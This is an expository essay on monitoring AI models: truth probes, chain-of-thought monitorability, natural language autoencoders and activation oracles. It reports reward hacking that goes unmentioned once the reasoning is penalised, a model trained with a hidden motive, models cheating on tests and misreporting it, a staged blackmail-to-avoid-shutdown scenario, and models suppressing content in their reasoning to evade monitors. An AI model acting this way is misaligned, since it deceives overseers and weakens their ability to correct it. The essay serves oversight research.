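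Labels from easy questions can help reveal what a model knows about harder ones. Researchers at EleutherAI trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt mentioned a character named Bob. They trained probes on truthful answers, then applied them while the model answered as Bob. They measured how often the probes scored a true statement higher than a false one. The best method recovered 89% of the performance lost between truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe. For example, if the score had dropped from 95% to 45%, recovering 89% of the loss would bring it back to 89.5%.

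This supports the optimistic view, since probes trained on easy cases worked on harder ones. But the researchers had installed the errors themselves, in models that otherwise represented the right answer, and they knew all the answers. Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran a test closer to the vault example, also in 2023. They built four sets of text-based cases in which several measurements could all show success even though someone had tampered with them. Their detection methods beat simple alternatives on most sets but still missed some tampering.

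In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried probes on more realistic lies. They trained a probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using simple honest and dishonest statements, then tested it on cases such as a model that conceals insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

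Even so, most alarms could be false in everyday use, as Patriot's threat labels could be when nearly all the aircraft around it were friendly. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then in 100,000 responses the probe would catch 95 to 99 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 999 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. Such a probe could choose responses for a closer check, but an operator could not assume that every flagged response was deceptive.

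*Liars' Bench* (2025) tested lie-detection methods on seven kinds of data and found that they systematically missed certain lies, especially those that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation alone. A reader can catch the other lies without a probe, so the methods did worst where people would most need them. Lie detection also differs from eliciting latent knowledge, because a human simulator might represent its answer as the one it was trained to give, with nothing in its activations that resembles an intention to deceive.

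A probe also answers only the question its designers thought to ask. It might show that the diamond is gone but not that the thief is still in the building. Natural language autoencoders, which translate a network's activations into English, are designed to give fuller answers.

### Written reasoning as a report

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text could serve as a report without anyone training a separate reporter. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call it a "unique opportunity" to look for the intent to misbehave, but warn that it is imperfect and may be fragile. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a chain of thought must include some of the steps the model relies on if the model can't solve the problem without writing down intermediate steps.

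A model's written reasoning can still leave out what decided its answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of the cases where the cue made it switch its answer, compared with 7% for a related model without reasoning training. Reasoning training may have made the reports much better, but someone who relied on them would still have missed the cue's influence in about two out of five of those cases.

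Models have also become less dependent on writing things down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous limit of about six minutes.

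These times measure how hard the problems are for people, so they don't apply directly to other kinds of work. But many judgments that machines and people hand to each other are quick for people too. Deciding whether a school bus has its lights on takes a few seconds. If a model can reach that kind of conclusion without writing anything, its written reasoning may not include the evidence it used.

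The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the test measured what models can do when instructed, it doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary use. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that such an ability can go unnoticed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its written reasoning, but no benchmark for measuring this existed when Google released it.

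OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds different causes for models' ability to reason without writing and their ability to control what they write. Models reason better without writing when initial training improves their text prediction, and after some design changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text from other models can both increase control over what models write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more capable.

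### What happens when training grades the reasoning

Google has described a case in which training itself made written reasoning a worse report. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the task. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the model's reasoning with its solutions over the course of the run:

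| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned hacks falling only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the change.

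The penalty created the same problem as the labels in the vault. Training rewarded reasoning that looked acceptable to the grader, and the model could produce such reasoning either by avoiding shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

After such training, clean reasoning, which doesn't mention hacking, is still some evidence that a solution is honest. Suppose that 10% of solutions are hacks and that honest solutions never mention hacking. If 11.2% of hacks go unmentioned, a solution with clean reasoning has a 1.2% chance of being a hack. If 36.4% go unmentioned, the chance is 3.9%. Both are below the 10% base rate, so clean reasoning is reassuring in either case, but a reader who still assumed the earlier rate of 11.2% would be overconfident. An admission of hacking remains strong evidence of a hack at either rate.

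### Asking a model about its own conduct

AISI also asked models that had broken the rules of cybersecurity tests about what they had done, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models described their behavior as wrong in fewer than half of the cases, and their visible reasoning was not a reliable way to catch them either.

Some of these answers may reflect a different idea of what counts as cheating rather than a false report. Models often acknowledged an action that met AISI's definition of cheating but described it as permitted. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, treated some prohibited actions as acceptable exceptions. AISI's use of "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply that a model meant to deceive anyone. A model that considers an action a permitted exception could truthfully deny having cheated, but its answer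 would still mislead the person asking.

Questions about specific actions depend less on a shared definition. An operator could ask which files a model opened, or where it found the answer, and compare the reply with the log. A difference in categories would not easily explain a false reply. But a log records only actions, so it can't confirm what a model concluded from the files it read.

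## Natural language autoencoders: translating internal states into English

Researchers have also tried to read a model's conclusions directly from its activations instead of relying on its own account. A natural language autoencoder writes a short English description of an activation and, unlike a truth probe, needs no question chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used it to audit Anthropic's models before release. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

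### From an activation to English and back

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code, in this case English text, and then rebuilds the input from the code. The researchers make two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from the description alone. Each activation comes from a single layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the model, at a single token (a word or part of a word).

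Call the activation h, the description z, and the reconstructor's attempt R(z). Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²,

which means subtracting the two lists number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up. The reconstructor learns by moving its attempts closer to the right activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

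Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions / average error of always guessing the mean activation).

If always guessing the mean gives an average error of 10 and the reconstructions give 3, the FVE is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so a description of a few hundred words preserved most of what distinguishes one activation from another. The FVE measures only how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true.

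The objective doesn't require readable English either, so two additions keep the text readable. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that stop at random points and writes what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. This warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting from the style it learned. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising.

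The two copies could still have developed a private code, as Hanabi agents do in self-play. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the points in finished descriptions, paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the text probably carried most of the information.

A disadvantage of the warm start is that the verbalizer begins by imitating the guesses of another model, Claude, which writes its summaries from the passages and never sees the activations. However, training does not directly favor a human simulator, because it does not reward the verbalizer for descriptions that people would believe.

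### What the audits found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with methods that did not assume the explanations were accurate. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of the model's activation at the end of that line, before it had written the next one, mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the explanation, and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activation at that point.

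The edit changed the rhyme about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other results made little sense, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". So the explanation was connected to something that affected the output. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have made that word more likely without changing any plan.

Another experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that did not name the answer it produced. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often after this edit than after a random change to its activations.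 The setup was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behavior through Anthropic's public service.

The most convincing check came from training examples, which people can read without having to trust the explanations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue to Russian in the message. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

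In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have assumed that the tool had returned 491. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone, though the graph does not settle which is true.

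### Whether the model thought it was being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one staged scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did not, and it wrote nothing about a test, but an explanation of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness of being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of a test for destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

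Nobody can observe this belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect it. The signs became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with being tested, and less common when they pushed the opposite way. Rewriting test prompts to seem more realistic reduced how often the signs appeared or made no difference.

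In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that these results show only that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. A state that responded to artificial wording or benchmark format would have produced the same results. An auditor who needs to know whether a model would behave differently outside the test cannot treat such a state as equivalent to recognition that the model is being tested.

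The percentages also depend on how many explanations the researchers read. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any one explanation mentioned a test. If a random 0.5% of explanations mentioned one, this rule would flag 22% of transcripts, but only 5% with ten tokens per response. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged, and even explanations of tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention it.

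### Finding a hidden motive

For a test with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others at Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed errors in the system that scores answers during training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and hid its reason for doing so. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits.

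Anthropic reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors who had only other tools for examining activations. This is good evidence that the autoencoder's explanations can reveal something a model conceals, although most of the audits that used them still failed.

The result also depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned some of the habits but not the scoring system that connected them. An auditor could not assume that nothing was wrong just because there was no warning, as with the silent stall warning on Flight 447.

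### Invented details

The explanations contain many false statements. In the couplet experiment, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared Opus 4.6's explanations with the passages the model had read, the passages supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about specific details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation included the name of a real historical source that the passage did not mention.

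The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, and it covers only claims that someone can check against the text. Nobody knows the rate for claims about what the model was planning or why it chose an answer, which are the claims an auditor most wants to use.

Other researchers have found similar problems in smaller models. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a test in which nearly every explanation contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. It also cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. An AI judge rated 21% of the autoencoder's claims as plausible after the warm start, but 7.6% at the end of training.

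The same researchers warm-started a second autoencoder on deliberately implausible descriptions. By the end of training, the judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, yet its FVE was 0.68, almost the same as the ordinary autoencoder's 0.70. The comparison shows that an autoencoder can score well even when its text is almost entirely false, though the figures for Opus 4.6 suggest that larger models may do better.

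### Why a good score does not prove a true description

Denamganaï proves that no score based only on reconstruction can guarantee a description that people will understand correctly. Suppose the verbalizer exchanges "Paris" and "Rome" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor exchanges them back before it computes the activation:

| | Ordinary pair | Pair that swaps the names |
|---|---|---|
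| Subject of the activation | Paris | Paris |
| Verbalizer writes | "Paris" | "Rome" |
| Reconstructor treats this as | "Paris" | "Paris" |
| Reconstruction error | Same | Same |
| Human reader concludes | Paris | **Rome** |

The same holds for any reversible change of wording. Let V(h) be the verbalizer's description, s a rule that replaces each text with a different one, and s⁻¹ the rule that reverses it. Then

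R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

The reconstructor ends up with the same text as before, so its error cannot change. As in Lewis's signalling game, the pair succeeds with any convention it shares, but the human reader knows only one such convention.

The proof shows that even a high score doesn't establish that a description is true, so people must check that in some other way. It does not show that real autoencoders swap names. The warm start teaches both copies ordinary English, and the paraphrasing tests found little sign of a private code.

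### Choosing the true account

In October 2026, Denamganaï directly tested whether explanations help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. The tests used released autoencoders for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and about 95 real conversations for each. Qwen2.5-7B wrote a short true account of one aspect of each conversation, then up to eight altered versions that changed one or two of its claims. For example, if a user had asked for a story about shifting between realities, an altered version might describe a story about time travel.

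An AI judge read the explanation of one activation from near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account. Because the wording of the accounts can give the answer away, Denamganaï repeated each test with an explanation from a different conversation. The measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score the right explanation closed. The results for Qwen were:

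| What the judge read | Score with the right text | Score with text from another conversation | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 99.9% | 60.3% | 99.7% |
| Transcript, with the true account reworded | 96.5% | 57.5% | 91.8% |
| Explanation | 61.5% | 56.3% | 12.0% |
| Explanation, with the true account reworded | 59.1% | 53.3% | 12.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. With Gemma's explanations, the judge closed about 25% of the gap. But when the competing accounts were true accounts of other conversations, most methods of reading Qwen's explanations closed more than half the gap. The explanations therefore conveyed what a conversation was about but few of the details that distinguished a true account from a false one.

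The near-perfect result with the transcript is partly due to the test's design, because Denamganaï had discarded rivals that a judge with the transcript could not reject. The test was also harder than normal use, in which auditors read explanations from many tokens. Some details may have been missing from the activation itself, since a simple probe also recovered little of them. An autoencoder isn't needed to learn what a transcript already shows.

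In another test, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, and the only way to tell them apart is to run the model without the hint.

A probe trained on the activations could often tell these cases apart. Given one case of each kind, it ranked them correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. But none of the explanations mentioned the hint, and no method of reading them closed more than 8% of the gap, so in this test the explanations lacked information that was in the activations. The test covered one kind of influence at one token, so an explanation from another point might have mentioned the hint.

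These failures do not seem to come from a private code between each verbalizer and its reconstructor. When choosing among close rivals, Gemma's reconstructor extracted as much from Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own reconstructor did, even though it had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer. Gemma's explanations contained some conventions that an outside reader missed, but both autoencoders did poorly even when their own reconstructors read the explanations.

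### Evidence that the words follow the activations

Results are more encouraging for simpler questions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations arithmetically. For the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". Across four open models, the target word, here "queen", appeared in 80% to 87% of the explanations of such combinations, and the subtracted word almost never did. The verbalizers had been trained only on ordinary activations, so they could not have memorized these combinations.

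The researchers also tested the method on models that others had trained to hide a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the altered models. The method was worse than the best existing techniques at detecting models that training had made more broadly harmful.

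These results are compatible with Denamganaï's, because finding one prominent word is easier than choosing between two detailed accounts that share most of their words. An auditor looking for a hidden motive may need to do both.

### Activation oracles

An auditor who already has a question can instead use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" The oracle is trained on questions with known answers. For example, researchers give a model an instruction, record its activations, and train the oracle to answer questions about that instruction. Denamganaï cites work in which oracles recovered secrets that a model had learned in training and that never appeared in its conversations.

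Asking a question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian could answer yes because the question makes that plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an autoencoder gives stronger evidence when it mentions Russian unprompted. They trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could shift scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, one oracle confidently made up a reason about memorable brand names.

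In Denamganaï's tests, an oracle for Gemma did no better than the autoencoder. With the oracle's descriptions, the judge closed 19% of the gap between close rivals, and the descriptions were almost useless for detecting the effect of a hint. But the oracle received only the request "Describe this text", which was not one of its training questions. A specific question might have produced better answers.

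Oracles and autoencoders share another weakness. Each is a full language model containing its own information, and Denamganaï cites research showing that such systems often report this information instead of what the other model contains. If an explanation correctly names the capital of a state, the fact may have come from the model that wrote the explanation.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

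Šekrst and Geld make a philosophical argument about why fluent explanations mislead. They divide a description into a part that identifies an internal state and a part that explains what the state does. In their example, the first part lists words the state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part calls the state the model's decision to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the score would be just as good without the explanation. A false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if its wording moved the reconstruction further from the activation.

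An experiment that deleted claims from explanations somewhat supports this view. Reconstruction worsened more when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed true claims about a passage than when they removed false ones. Among false claims, removing those related to the passage worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score rises with closeness to the subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually closest. The trends were noisy, and the experiment did not include claims about the model's reasoning.

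The edits from "rabbit" to "mouse" and from "reward" to "penalty" are better evidence because they changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept that these states influenced the output but question whether the second edit revealed a belief, since the model might have responded to it as it would to a new instruction penalizing even numbers.

They propose three conditions for using an explanation as evidence:

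- Researchers should test a sample of its claims about a state's role by changing the state and observing the model's behavior.
- Each explanation should list what identifies the state separately from what the state supposedly does, and mark untested claims as hypotheses.
- The standard of proof should rise with the cost of a mistake, and auditors should treat the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for the others.

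The first condition is practical because the reconstructor already turns an edited explanation into a change that researchers can apply to the model. The last condition is more cautious than the evidence requires. Claims about a model's reasoning may well be wrong more often than claims about a passage, but nobody has measured both error rates.

### Reading for themes

Because single explanations may be unreliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across nearby tokens, and confirming important findings by other methods. In their data, claims about themes were more accurate than claims about details, and true claims recurred more often than false ones. But checking for recurrence cannot catch errors that the verbalizer makes consistently.

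Šekrst and Geld object that independent confirmation is hardest to get when it is most needed. Researchers knew the model's hidden motive in the auditing test because Anthropic had planted it, but nobody knows in advance what a model is concealing on its own. This is a serious limit, though an explanation can still lead auditors to evidence that doesn't depend on it, as it did with the Russian answers.

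The method is also too slow for many operators. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of text. The method may suit an investigation lasting days, but a driver or pilot who has to take control within seconds could not use it.

Anthropic now has more reason to read activations despite these problems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less in the text for people to monitor. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team shifted its focus over the year to December 2026 from fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey says this ability also makes it more urgent to improve,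 evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.
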